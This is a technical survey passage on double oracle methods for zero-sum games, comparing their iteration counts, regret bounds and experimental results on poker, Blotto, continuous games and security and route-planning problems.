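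In XDO, a response that gains more than ε must include a move at some information state that none of the player's collected plans includes there. Every iteration except the last adds at least one such move, so the number of iterations is at most the number of information states, including those where the game has ended. On Zhang and Sandholm's zero-sum tree with $k$ separate games, each player starts with one bit in each game and can add at most $k$ more, so XDO stops within $2k + 1$ iterations however ties are broken. The plain algorithm can take more than $2^{k-1}$ iterations on the same tree.

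XDO can also add moves in many places at once. McAleer and colleagues consider $k$ identical matching games with $n$ moves each, where chance picks which one the players play. In every iteration, at least one player gains a new move in each of the $k$ games, so XDO finishes within $2n$ iterations for any $k$.

This guarantee doesn't help with the bigger-number game, where a player observes only her own earlier bits. She has $2^k - 1$ information states, so a bound of one iteration per information state is again exponential in $k$. The actual number of iterations depends on the bits that the oracle's best response assigns to information states it never reaches. If these are 0s, XDO climbs from (0, 0) one number at a time, exactly as the plain algorithm does. If they are 1s, adding the number 010 also permits 011, adding 100 also permits 111, and the run ends at iteration $k + 1$.

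On ordinary Leduc hold'em, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than the plain algorithm after 150, and it reached an exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the iterations. The paper calls the plain algorithm PSRO, which is the name of the version with learned best responses. The comparison slightly favours XDO, because the plain algorithm used payoffs estimated from 100 games per pair of plans, and the noise could have slowed it. The sequence-form algorithm also took more iterations than XDO, since it adds moves only along the paths a best response can reach. On the worked example in Bošanský and colleagues' paper, the sequence-form algorithm takes four steps, compared with three for XDO.

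Seven iterations of XDO on Leduc poker can involve solving nearly the whole game. No information state there has more than three legal moves, so as few as three plans per player could allow every move. The plain algorithm's restricted game after seven iterations is a table of at most 49 cells. McAleer and colleagues therefore say that iteration counts give an incomplete comparison. Unlike the plain algorithm's table, however, XDO's restricted game can never grow larger than the original game.

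Comparisons of total work are less one-sided. A version of the $k$-game test with slightly altered payoffs measured exploitability against running time as $k$ increased from 2 to 128. The plain algorithm fell far behind as $k$ grew. XDO did well, but so did CFR, which ran on the whole game without oracles.

XDO should beat CFR when an equilibrium needs only a few of the available moves. If every move in the matching games has $m$ copies, XDO adds at most $2n$ moves per player in each game, however large $m$ is. (The paper's proposition gives $2n$ as the total over all the games, but its proof counts the moves in only one game.) On a version of Leduc with two copies of each move, XDO beat CFR+, an improved form of CFR, at equal numbers of visited states. Its lead shrank when the oracle chose randomly among equally good copies, because the restricted game then filled with duplicates.

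### Counting the total work

Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, pointed out that those visited states did not include the ones searched for best responses. They aimed to count both, in a framework that covers XDO and several related algorithms. The algorithm runs CFR on the current restricted game and computes best responses after every $m$ rounds. If a response contains a new move, it expands the restricted game and restarts CFR from scratch. They call one round of CFR an "iteration", so the number of restricted games, $k$, is closest to the iteration count used elsewhere in the literature.

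They prove that $k$ is at least the largest number of moves that an equilibrium has to mix at any one information state, and at most the total number of information states. They then measured it for XDO, running until the strategies were within 0.001 of equilibrium:

| Game | Positions in the tree | Restricted games, $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards, one bet) | 58 | 20 |
| Leduc hold'em | 9,457 | 16 |
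| Leduc with two copies of each move | 468,517 | 17 |
| Oshi-Zumo (a bidding game) | 60,533 | 34 |

Their paper labels the middle column as information sets, but the figures match the number of positions. Kuhn poker, for example, has 58 positions but 12 information sets. Either way, a larger game didn't always have a larger $k$. Kuhn poker needed more restricted games than a version of Leduc with 8,000 times as many positions.

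The paper's comparison table gives the worst-case number of samples, meaning visits to information states, that each of three algorithms needs for a given accuracy. For XDO, this number is exponential in $k$, with a term proportional to $4^k$. It grows with $k^2$ for an algorithm that computes a best response after every CFR round, and linearly in $k$ for *periodic double oracle*, which computes one every $c$ rounds.

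The exponential term comes from XDO's stopping threshold. According to Tang and colleagues, who relied on the published code, XDO halves the permitted error after each restricted game. CFR's error bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. After 16 restricted games, the number of rounds needed to guarantee the permitted error has grown by a factor of $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion.

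The appendix of *XDO* describes a schedule that lowers the threshold much more slowly, starting at 0.35 and reducing it by 2 percent per iteration. Tang and colleagues' proof also covers other rates. At this rate, the factor is about 1.9 after 16 restricted games and about 4 after 34. The term is still exponential in $k$, but it would be harmless at the values of $k$ they measured. All these figures are also worst-case guarantees, and CFR usually converges faster than its guarantee.

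In the paper that introduced it, periodic double oracle did better than XDO on most of the games tested. On a sequential version of Colonel Blotto, XDO was still much more exploitable than periodic double oracle after a million visits to information states. Computing best responses too often also wasted time. On Leduc poker, exploitability fell fastest when periodic double oracle computed them every 50 or 100 rounds, and far more slowly when it did so after every round.

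### Choosing when to respond

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, worked out how often a program should respond. Let $X$ be the number of information states in the final restricted game, $A$ the largest number of moves at any of them, and ε the target error. If the program responds every $m$ rounds, their bound on the samples for one restricted game is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

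$$\frac{A X^3}{\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \frac{A X^3}{\varepsilon^2 m} \;+\; X m .$$

The first term is the work of CFR, which doesn't depend on $m$. The second is the work of computing best responses, which falls as they become rarer. The third is the CFR work wasted between the moment when the restricted game is solved well enough and the next best response. The last two are equal when $m = \sqrt{A}\,X/\varepsilon$, which gives the smallest total. *Adaptive double oracle*, or AdaDO, recalculates this $m$ for each restricted game from its current size. Its total over $k$ restricted games is proportional to

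$$\frac{k A X^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2k\sqrt{A}\,X^2}{\varepsilon},$$

so it grows linearly in $k$, and XDO's exponential term is gone.

The bound is optimistic because it counts each best response as a search of only the restricted game, but an exact oracle also has to examine moves outside it. This can take nearly as much computation as searching the whole tree, in which case the best $m$ would be even larger than the formula gives.

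In practice, the formula's $m$ is already far too large. For a restricted game with all 936 of Leduc's information states, three moves at each and a target error of 0.001, the formula gives about 1.6 million rounds between best responses, whereas the best periodic versions in the 2023 tests used 50 or 100. The practical version of AdaDO therefore multiplies $m$ by a constant of at most 1 and computes a best response early if exploitability stops falling. The 2024 paper presents AdaDO as needing no extensive tuning, but the practical version has three settings. It reduced exploitability faster than a tuned periodic version on Blotto, Leduc, Leduc with copied moves and a larger Kuhn poker, and about as fast on the other games.

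They also replaced full passes through the restricted game with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples play at random. On the larger Kuhn poker, adaptive double oracle needed 1.7 million visits to positions to reach an exploitability of 0.005, the periodic version needed 3.6 million, and Monte Carlo CFR on the whole game needed 43 million. On ordinary Kuhn poker, the three methods needed 35 million, 95 million and 88 million visits respectively to reach 0.0003, so the periodic version did slightly worse than Monte Carlo CFR without double oracle. Results varied widely between runs, and for Monte Carlo CFR on the larger game the spread exceeded the average.

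### Keeping what earlier restricted games taught

The factor $k$ in these bounds comes from treating the restricted games as $k$ unrelated problems. Each restricted game contains the previous one, so much of what CFR has computed for the old moves should still be useful. Tang and colleagues tried a *warm start*, which keeps the accumulated figures for old moves and gives new moves a small positive value. On the larger Kuhn poker, this reduced exploitability to as little as a hundred-millionth of what the same methods reached without it. It made little difference in several other games, and they have no proof that it improves the worst case.

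For mixtures of whole plans, Wang and colleagues' *Virtual Double Oracle* gives each new plan the weight it would have had if it had been available from the start. It uses the learning rule behind Dziwoki and Horčík's Gumbel noise, which weights each plan by its total payoff against the opponent's past play. Expected payoffs add up, so a plan's total payoff over $t$ past rounds is exactly $t$ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy, and one calculation gives the new plan's weight. If two old plans have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Restarting the learning rule would give each plan probability 1/3 and discard the evidence that the first plan was better than the second.

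After $T$ rounds with $k$ plans in the larger population, the earlier method that restarts has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \ln k / T}$. Wang and colleagues' method improves this to $\sqrt{k/T}$ if the cost of inserting new plans grows no faster than $k$, a condition their measurements support. This bound covers only deviations to plans already in the populations. In the experiments, a version that gives less weight to the reconstructed history often did better than the exact version, because full weights can concentrate play on too few plans. Both versions still mix whole plans at the root, so both need at least $m + 1$ plans in a game with $m$ independent choices.

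## Iteration counts measured in games that can be solved exactly

Worst-case proofs don't establish how many iterations the double oracle algorithm takes on games that weren't constructed to make it slow. Researchers have measured this on games small enough for a program to compute every best response exactly. Exact best responses make the stopping test reliable and rule out oracle error as the cause of a long run.

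### Robot routes and sensor placements

McMahan and colleagues reported the first iteration counts in the paper that introduced the algorithm. They used a map of one hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with overturned tables and boxes as obstacles, divided into square cells between 10 and 50 centimetres wide. The robot starts from a fixed cell and can move in 16 compass directions. It receives a penalty equal to the length of each move, plus a further penalty in cells that a sensor can see, which falls from 20 beside the sensor to 10 at the edge of its range. They averaged each result over five runs and compared the algorithm with the commercial solver CPLEX, run on the linear program for the whole game.

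| Grid | Sensor placements | Iterations | Double oracle time | Whole-game program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 × 226 | 16 | 17 | 39.8 s | not attempted |
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 15 | 1.9 s | 56.8 s |
| 135 × 113 | 32 | 14 | 10.2 s | 1,266 s |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | 15 | 41.1 s | not attempted |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 30 | 18.3 s | 8,713 s |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 30 | 10.5 s | 2,835 s |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 47 | 8.4 s | 104.2 s |

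CPLEX took between 12 and 476 times as long as double oracle on the five problems it finished. It ran low on memory on the three problems where it needed more than a thousand seconds, which accounts for part of the largest differences.

With 32 placements, the iteration count stays at 14 or 15 while the grid grows from 2,430 cells to 60,794. A finer grid has vastly more routes, but the algorithm needs no more of them. On the smallest grid, the count rises from 15 to 47 when the placements increase from 32 to 328. Grid size mostly affects the time per iteration. With 32 placements, this rises from about 0.13 seconds on the smallest grid to 2.7 seconds on the largest, a factor of about 22 for 25 times as many cells. McMahan and colleagues found that the robot's shortest-path searches took at least 90 percent of the running time.

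A theorem that Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley published in 1950 helps explain this pattern. If a game has only one equilibrium, as almost every payoff table does, both players mix the same number of pure strategies in it. That number can't exceed the number of strategies the player with fewer options has. With 32 placements, the robot therefore needs to mix at most 32 routes, however fine the grid is.

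The theorem limits how many routes an equilibrium needs, but the algorithm may collect many more than that, as it does in the bigger-number game. The robot problems don't fit the theorem closely either. The run with 16 placements took 17 iterations, slightly more than the run with 32. The opponent starts with one placement and can add only 15 others, so at least one iteration must have added a route but no placement.

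The opponent's equilibrium strategy on this map puts a total probability of 0.99 on four placements, so it uses at least five. If that is typical of the problems with 32 placements, the runs took at most three times as many iterations as there are placements in that strategy. McMahan and colleagues describe their results on other maps as qualitatively similar, but they give figures only for this one. Seven problems on one map are too few to establish how the iteration count grows with the number of placements.

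### A guarantee that depends on the population

The opponent in the robot problems has few options. In most large games both players have many, and Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Online Double Oracle* that the size of the equilibrium's support then determines how many strategies a run collects. They also proved a convergence rate that depends on the final number of strategies collected instead of the size of the game.

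In each round of their algorithm, each player mixes the strategies in her population by *multiplicative weights*, the learning rule behind Dziwoki and Horčík's noisy fictitious play, so the algorithm never solves a restricted game. The rule favours strategies that have done well so far, and a *learning rate* sets how strongly it favours them. After each round, each player computes a best response to the opponent's average play since her own population last grew. If this response is new, she adds it to her population, gives all her strategies equal weight and starts a new average.

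A player's *regret* is the amount by which her total loss exceeds that of the best single strategy against the same opposing play. If losses lie between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights on $i$ strategies has a regret of at most $\sqrt{T_i \ln i / 2}$ over $T_i$ rounds. A player who starts with one strategy and ends with $k$ goes through $k$ stretches of play, one for each population size. During a stretch, no strategy outside her population can have done better than the best one inside it, because the oracle would have returned it and ended the stretch. Adding up the stretches and dividing by the total number of rounds, $T$, gives an average regret of at most

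$$\sqrt{\frac{k \ln k}{2T}}.$$

The gap between the bounds for the players' average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets.

This formula doesn't depend on $n$, the number of strategies in the game. But multiplicative weights on all $n$ strategies has an average regret of at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$, which is a smaller bound unless $n$ is greater than $k^k$. Suppose both players end with 20 strategies and ε is 0.1. The guarantee of Dinh and colleagues then requires about 12,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights on all strategies requires about 4,200 for a game with $2^{30}$ strategies, and would require more than 12,000 only if the game had over $10^{26}$.

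The new method saves work within each round because a player stores and updates weights only for the strategies in her population. But she needs a best response from the full game in every round, so $T$ also counts oracle calls. The closest match to an iteration count is $k$, because the plain algorithm takes at least $k$ iterations if the larger of the two players' final populations has $k$ strategies.

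### Does the population grow with the support?

Dinh and colleagues have no proof that $k$ is small, and they acknowledge that in the worst case it equals the total number of strategies. They expect it to be small because the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium, so each population must eventually contain the strategies that the equilibrium mixes. This explains why $k$ can't be much smaller than the equilibrium's support, but it doesn't give an upper bound on $k$.

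They support the claim partly by measuring equilibrium supports in 15 payoff tables from an earlier study:

| Game | Strategies in the table | Strategies in the support |
|---|---|---|
| Disc game | 1,000 | 27 |
| Connect Four | 1,470 | 23 |
| Go on a 3 × 3 board | 1,933 | 13 |
| Colonel Blotto, 5 units on 4 battlefields | 56 | 6 |
| Elo game with noise | 1,000 | 6 |
| Normal Bernoulli game | 1,000 | 5 |
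| Random game of skill | 1,000 | 5 |
| StarCraft agents from AlphaStar | 888 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe, misère tic-tac-toe, Quoridor on a 3 × 3 board, a parity game, and the Elo, transitive and triangular games | 160 to 1,404 | 1 |

Outside Blotto, the support is never more than 3 percent of the table. But some of these tables hold only a small sample of the game's strategies, and the support in a sample can differ from the support in the full game. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has nine opening moves and, for each of the opponent's eight answers, seven possible replies. That makes $9 \times 7^8$ plans, or almost 52 million, before counting any later moves, and the table has 880 plans.

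The other evidence is an experiment on payoff tables of random numbers between 0 and 1. Dinh and colleagues fixed the number of columns, increased the number of rows, and ran their learner as the row player until play converged, using 20 random seeds per setting. The row player's population at first grew with the number of rows but soon levelled off, at a larger size when the support was larger. They conclude that $k$ depends linearly on the support and not on the size of the game.

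According to a footnote, however, they controlled the support only by fixing the number of columns. The experiment therefore varied the length of the table's shorter side, much as McMahan and colleagues did by varying the number of placements, and the results showed the same pattern. Neither study varied the support while keeping the shorter side the same.

The bigger-number game separates the two, and the linear relationship fails there. The online version responds to averages of past play, so it climbs one number at a time, as fictitious play does. From (0, 0), each step up adds a number to a player's population, so the larger population ends with at least half of all the numbers, although the equilibrium needs only one. Any bound on $k$ in terms of the support must therefore depend on a property that the bigger-number game lacks.

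In a symmetric game with random payoffs, the equilibrium mixes about half of all the strategies on average, according to a 2004 theorem by Johan Jonasson. Dinh and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that supports are smaller than games. A support of that size meets their formal assumption, which requires only that each player's support be smaller than the shorter side of the table. But it also means that an exact run on a random symmetric game with 1,000 strategies needs about 500 iterations, however the best responses are chosen.

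An approximate equilibrium needs far fewer strategies than an exact one. In a random symmetric game with $2^{30}$ strategies, an exact equilibrium would mix about half a billion. Lipton and Young's sampling argument shows that 1,040 are enough to come within 0.1 of optimal. The iteration count measured on a random game therefore depends heavily on the tolerance ε at which the experimenter stopped.

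### Poker, Goofspiel and Blotto

Dinh and colleagues report that their online version of double oracle beat the plain version on almost all of the 15 tables. However, they solved each restricted game with multiplicative weights, which can take thousands of rounds, and counted every round. A linear program would have solved such small games exactly. The comparison shows that repeatedly solving restricted games by a slow method takes many rounds, but it doesn't measure how many best responses each algorithm needs. They did count best responses in separate tests on Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, where the online version again beat the double oracle methods they tried. In those tests, though, they added random noise to the best responses for the PSRO methods.

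In the *Virtual Double Oracle* experiments, Wang and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of exact best responses. They tested their virtual method with and without a discount on the reconstructed record. For the uniform-reset baseline, they changed Dinh and colleagues' online version to respond to the opponent's average over the whole run, so that all the weight-based methods used the same oracle in the same way. They also ran plain double oracle, which solves each restricted game and responds to its equilibrium.

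The games included Goofspiel with four cards, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Liar's Dice with one five-sided die each. Blotto had 10 coins on three battlefields, which gives a 66 × 66 table. The next table lists exploitability after 200 responses per player, on a scale where the game's largest payoff is 1:

| Game | Plain double oracle | Uniform reset | Virtual | Discounted virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
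| Kuhn poker | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0048 | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 |
| Leduc with eight cards | 0.0050 | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 |
| Goofspiel | 0.012 | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Blotto | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.0086 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.104 | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 |

Plain double oracle is the least exploitable on all six games, even though Wang and colleagues gave the discounted method an advantage by picking its discount for each game after seeing the results. The best discount ranged from 2 to 50.

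This is partly because the weight-based methods return an average of everything they played, including poor early rounds. To remove this effect, Wang and colleagues also solved the final restricted game of each method and measured how exploitable its equilibrium was. On Leduc poker, exploitability was 0.051 for the uniform reset, 0.027 for the virtual method and 0.0048 for plain double oracle. On Goofspiel, it was 0.366, 0.181 and 0.012. In these games, responding to an exact restricted equilibrium produced a better population than responding to average play. The plain algorithm was the better choice when iterations are slow because best responses take a lot of computation.

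Kuhn poker also tests the idea that the support determines the size of the population. Its equilibrium mixes two plans, according to a May 2026 workshop paper by Wang and colleagues on an earlier version of their method. In the later experiments, the virtual method's population contained an exact equilibrium after about 20 best responses, while the uniform reset needed about 55. Both methods started from the same plans, so the difference comes from how they weighted the plans they already had, which affects the oracle's next response. On Leduc poker, the populations reached about 130 plans, while the support is six or more, according to the workshop paper.

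The ranking of the weight-based methods changed when Wang and colleagues made the best responses inaccurate. In one test, the oracle replaced each move of the true best response with a random legal move with probability 0.1. On Leduc poker, the virtual method then had an exploitability of 0.031, worse than the uniform reset's 0.022, but a discount of 50 lowered it to 0.017. A likely reason is that an undiscounted record relies too heavily on early, unreliable responses. Wang and colleagues didn't run plain double oracle with inaccurate responses, so its lead in the table has been shown only for exact oracles.

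### How much an added strategy costs

The virtual method has a better guarantee than uniform resets because inserting a plan costs less. Wang and colleagues define the cost of an insertion as the logarithm of the growth in total weight. In the earlier example, where a plan of weight 3 joined two with weights 2 and 1, the total doubled, so the cost is $\ln 2$. If a player starts with $k_0$ plans, her insertions cost $I$ in total and she learns at rate $\eta$, her regret after $T$ rounds against the plans in her final population is at most

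$$\frac{\ln k_0 + I}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

A uniform reset with $j$ plans adds $\ln j$ to a term in the guarantee, because the player starts learning again with no preference among them. Over a run that ends with $k$ plans, the resets add about $k \ln k$ in total. If each insertion in the virtual method adds at most some constant $c$, the total is only about $ck$, which removes the $\ln k$ from the guarantee and leaves a rate of order $\sqrt{k/T}$.

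The workshop version claimed a much stronger rate, of order $\sqrt{\ln k/T}$. Its proof treated the run as a single learner with all $k$ plans from the first round. Such a learner may put weight on plans the real player hasn't discovered yet, so the real player has to play something else. The November version accounts for the resulting loss.

Nobody has proved that insertions have a constant cost, so Wang and colleagues measured it. They divided the total cost at each point by the number of plans collected so far and recorded the highest ratio in each setting. On random tables the ratio rose from 2.8 at 25 × 25 to 3.9 at 100 × 100 and 4.0 at 250 × 250. It was 1.0 on Leduc poker and 0.7 on Kuhn poker. The virtual method has the better guarantee when the ratio is below $\ln k$. For Leduc, with about 130 plans, $\ln k$ is 4.9, so the guaranteed gap would be less than half as large. On the largest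 random tables, $\ln k$ is at most 5.5, so the improvement would be small. These comparisons assume that the ratios, which were measured at a single fixed learning rate, also hold at the rate the guarantee requires.

### From small games to large ones

An exact oracle for poker goes through the whole game tree. The iteration counts for sequential games in these tests therefore come from games that CFR or a single linear program could solve without double oracle.

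A count from one small game also doesn't show how the count grows with the size of the game. The bigger-number game with eight numbers takes fewer iterations than the 20 responses the virtual method needed on Kuhn poker, so its count gives no reason to think that larger versions are hard. Measuring growth requires running the same kind of game at several sizes, as McMahan and colleagues did with their grids. Wang and colleagues tested one such pair, Leduc poker with six cards and with eight. Plain double oracle was about equally exploitable on both after 200 responses, but a step from six cards to eight is too small to predict what happens with a 52-card deck.

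### Games with infinitely many strategies

In games with infinitely many strategies, the number of strategies puts no limit on the iteration count. Adam and colleagues proved that the algorithm still stops for every positive ε if payoffs are continuous and each player's strategies form a closed and bounded set. Every such game has an ε-equilibrium that mixes finitely many strategies, although in some of them every exact equilibrium spreads probability over uncountably many.

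One of their test games has a simple solution. The row player picks $x$ and the column player picks $y$, both between −1 and 1, and he pays her

$$5xy - 2x^2 - 2xy^2 - y.$$

If she picks $x = 0.2$, the payment is $-0.08 - 0.4y^2$, so his best replies are $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, which both give $-0.48$. If he plays 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22, the average payment is $-2x^2 + 0.8x - 0.56$, which is highest at $x = 0.2$. The equilibrium therefore needs one strategy for her and two for him.

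Adam and colleagues plotted the upper and lower bounds for this game, and double oracle closed the gap between them much sooner than fictitious play. In a second game, with a more irregular payoff, double oracle ended with a mixture of four points, while fictitious play spread its choices over a continuous range with peaks near those four. For both games they found best responses by checking a grid of evenly spaced points, so the games they actually ran were large but finite.

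Votroubek (2026), in *Algorithms and Iterative Methods for Infinite Games*, tested a much larger collection of games with multiple oracle, an extension of double oracle that also handles games that aren't zero-sum or have more than two players. Most of its best responses come from a solver that searches the whole strategy space and proves how far its answer can be from the best one. He reports iteration counts at ε = 0.001 for 60 games outside the Blotto family. More than half took four iterations or fewer, and only two took more than 13. The 13 polynomial games in which the players have opposite interests took 2 to 22 iterations, with a median of 7.

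The number of strategies in the answer can be misleading in these games. One game in the thesis has the same solution as the example above, to within rounding, and multiple oracle took nine iterations to find it. Its answer for the row player mixes 0.18 and 0.2, although 0.2 alone would be enough. Another answer gives equal probability to −0.03804, −0.03802 and −0.03801. When a good strategy lies somewhere on a continuous scale, successive best responses can get closer and closer to it, and each one counts as a new strategy. Much of the count then reflects how precisely the algorithm has located a few points.

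The two longest runs each took 22 iterations. In the solution to the first game, the column player mixes four strategies, and the row player puts 97 percent of her probability on one strategy and the rest on two others close to it. In the solution to the second, one player mixes 11 strategies and the other mixes 12. Votroubek notes that much smaller equilibria of the second game are already known, so this was another long run that ended at a large equilibrium of a game that has a small one.

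The choice of ε also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In one of Votroubek's games the payoffs exceed a million, so a tolerance of 0.001 would have required about nine correct digits. He first multiplied those payoffs by 0.001, and the algorithm then took two iterations.

Martin and Sandholm (2026), in *Incremental Multiple Oracle*, keep a fixed number of strategies per player and gradually move them towards better responses. This avoids collecting near-duplicates and keeps memory use constant, but the method no longer adds a best response at each step. Each iteration is a small adjustment, and one training epoch has 100,000 of them, so their number can't be compared with a double oracle count.

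## Iteration counts in security and route planning

Police forces, park rangers and armies face games much like McMahan's robot problem. A defender places a few checkpoints or patrols, an attacker chooses a target or a route, and each loses by being predictable. After the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, the city's police began running a limited number of inspection checkpoints on its roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this as a zero-sum game. The police choose a fixed number of streets, and the attacker chooses a path from the coast to one of several targets. He earns the target's value if his path has no checkpoint on it, and nothing otherwise. On a map of southern Mumbai with 252 intersections, the attacker has at least $10^{12}$ paths, and the police have about $10^{10}$ ways to place four checkpoints.

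### When the best response is itself hard

McMahan's robot is penalized for every exposed square it crosses, and the penalties add up, so a shortest-path search can find its best response. An attacker can be stopped only once, so the risks of the streets on a path can't always be added. Suppose the police block streets A and B together with probability 0.3 and otherwise block neither. A path through both streets then has a risk of 0.3, but adding the risks of the two streets gives 0.6. Jain and colleagues proved that finding the attacker's best path is NP-hard. Finding the police's best response is also NP-hard, because they must pick a few streets that together block as many of the attacker's likely paths as possible. An earlier program, RANGER, added the risks. On 45-intersection maps of the city, it gave a suboptimal answer in 90 percent of trials, and the police lost 215 more than necessary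 on average, in games where the average target was worth 500.

*Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which two sides, such as a patrol and a smuggler, move through a network. If the attacker is penalized at every encounter, a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time without oracles. If the first encounter ends the game, even computing a best response is NP-hard. In that case the paper uses the double oracle algorithm and, like Jain and colleagues, computes best responses with *mixed-integer programs*, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take exponential time in the worst case, but commercial solvers often solve them quickly.

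An attacker's budget can also make an oracle hard to compute. In *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025), a vehicle called Blue picks a road route, and an adversary called Red attacks a set of road segments within its budget. Penalties add up along the route, so Blue's oracle is a shortest-path search. Red's oracle must find the most damaging set within the budget, which is the knapsack problem. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a standard method solves it quickly when the budget is a small whole number.

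In *Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games*, Horčík, Torralba and colleagues (2022) use a general-purpose planning program as one player's oracle. That player needs a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and the other secretly picks one of a list of cost functions. In their main example, a ranger walks a circuit of limited length through a park and a poacher sets one snare. The planner finds the circuit with the lowest average cost over the poacher's choices, and the poacher's oracle checks every location.

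### How many iterations these problems take

The next table gives the iteration counts. For the three route problems, each range runs from a Red budget of 1 to a budget of 6.

| Problem | Size | Iterations | Time | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints on an artificial network (Jain and colleagues) | 50 nodes | 210 | – | gap of 1% of the highest target value |
| The same run | 50 nodes | 310 | – | exact |
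| Route within coastal California (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer) | 10,440 nodes | 37–99 | 2.4–8.8 s | gap of 0.1 |
| Route from the California desert to the coast | 56,410 nodes | 53–140 | 20–84 s | gap of 0.1 |
| Supply route in eastern Ukraine | 5,730 nodes | 19–49 | 1.2–2.7 s | gap of 0.1 |
| Ranger patrols (Horčík and colleagues) | 90 tasks | 18 on average, 60 at most | up to 30 min | equilibrium or time limit |

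There are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose six of the 158,676 road segments on the largest map, yet the double oracle run ends after 140 iterations. On the shorter California route, against a Red budget of 6, a vehicle that follows the equilibrium mixture gets through 70 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if it always takes the fastest road.

These counts grow slowly with the size of the map. The largest map has ten times as many nodes as the Ukrainian one but takes just under three times as many iterations. Raising Red's budget from 1 to 6 multiplies the count by about 2.6 on all three maps. On the shorter California route, Blue's equilibrium mixture includes hardly any more routes as Red's budget grows, but the count still rises from 37 to 99. The extra iterations may come from Red's side of the game, since Red has many similar bridges to attack there.

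The structure of the checkpoint network gives a minimum number of iterations to compare with the actual count. In such networks, every node has a one-way road to every later node, and the attacker travels from the first to the last. The first node has 49 outgoing roads. If he uses any of them more often than the others, the police can block that road and the next busiest, and catch him more often than they would at equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy therefore takes each road with probability 1/49 and mixes at least 49 paths. If the sample network had a single target, as Jain and colleagues' definition of these networks says, the exact run took about six times the minimum number of iterations.

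Černý, Ling and colleagues found a similar relation in their patrol games. When a run stopped, the populations held no more than about two to five times as many paths as the approximate equilibrium used. The payoffs mattered more than the size of the map. In one game on a 5 × 5 grid, the attacker's reward for leaving is multiplied by a factor γ for every step he has stayed. With the grid and paths unchanged, running time, population sizes and support sizes all rose steeply once γ exceeded 1, because an attacker who gains by staying has to keep moving unpredictably. In a game about poaching in a New York state park, allowing longer walks sometimes made the problem easier, because the poacher could then reach a rich habitat and went there almost every time.

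In the planning tasks, too, runs with larger supports generally took more iterations. On one park map with 21 locations, the algorithm ran for 54 iterations and ended with a mixture of 14 circuits against 15 snare positions. But some small parks took tens of iterations and ended with a single circuit. In those parks the ranger could visit every location in one walk, and the algorithm had to try many incomplete circuits before it found the complete one. A long run can therefore end at a single pure strategy in ordinary problems as well as in constructed ones like the bigger-number game.

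### Where the time goes

The oracles take most of the time, as they did in the 2003 robot tests, though the later papers give no percentages. In Jain and colleagues' run, solving the restricted game took far less time per iteration than running either oracle. Černý, Ling and colleagues say the time spent on restricted games is typically negligible. Horčík and colleagues say the planner took the vast majority of their computation time. Their later iterations took longer because mixtures of many cost functions gave the planner a more irregular problem, which slowed it down.

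The total time can fall a lot without any change in what counts as a solution. On the 252-intersection map, Jain and colleagues' program took 17 seconds for one checkpoint and 34,345 seconds, over nine hours, for four. Two years later, *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) solved the four-checkpoint problem in 31 seconds. Its program, SNARES, first tries a quick heuristic for each player. For the police, the heuristic repeatedly adds the street that blocks the most remaining expected damage. If the resulting strategy gains more than 0.001, the program adds it to the restricted game and moves on. Otherwise it calls the exact oracle, so a run can't end until both exact oracles have failed to find an improvement.

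On random 50-node networks, heuristics alone cut the average time from 330 seconds to 4.5. SNARES needed the attacker's exact oracle in 16 percent of iterations and the police's in 2 percent. With a better starting set as well, it solved the road network of the whole city, which has 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, this took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, 7,289 for five and 101 for fifteen, so the middle of the range was the hardest. The paper reports times, not iteration counts, for these runs. A heuristic response may be worse than a best response, so SNARES could well take more iterations than the older program and still run a thousand times faster.

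Černý, Ling and colleagues stopped each mixed-integer program after one second. On a map of Lower Manhattan, this made runs up to about three times faster, and the final populations were almost the same size as with exact best responses.

### Better starting sets

In 2011, Jain and colleagues tried to shorten their runs by starting with sensible checkpoint placements, such as ones on the smallest set of streets that cuts the attacker off. None of these starts helped much, and some lengthened the run because the larger police population slowed the calculations. The 2013 program chooses starting strategies for both players. It considers only the most valuable target, samples checkpoint placements from the smallest set of streets that isolates it, and adds a short path that evades each placement. Without the heuristics, this start cut the average time from 330 seconds to 77, while random checkpoint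 placements raised it to 435.

Wang and colleagues' CAP-DO experiments measured how a learned starting set affects the iteration count. A defender inspects three sites and an attacker hits three, so each player has 4,060 plans with 30 sites and 9,880 with 40. Site values, costs and the benefit of hitting particular pairs change from game to game. The program solves 100 training games and records which plans the algorithm added or used in the final mixture. A ranking model learns from these records, and its top 50 plans for each player form the starting set for a new game. The stopping test is still exact and allows a gap of 0.05 on a normalised scale.

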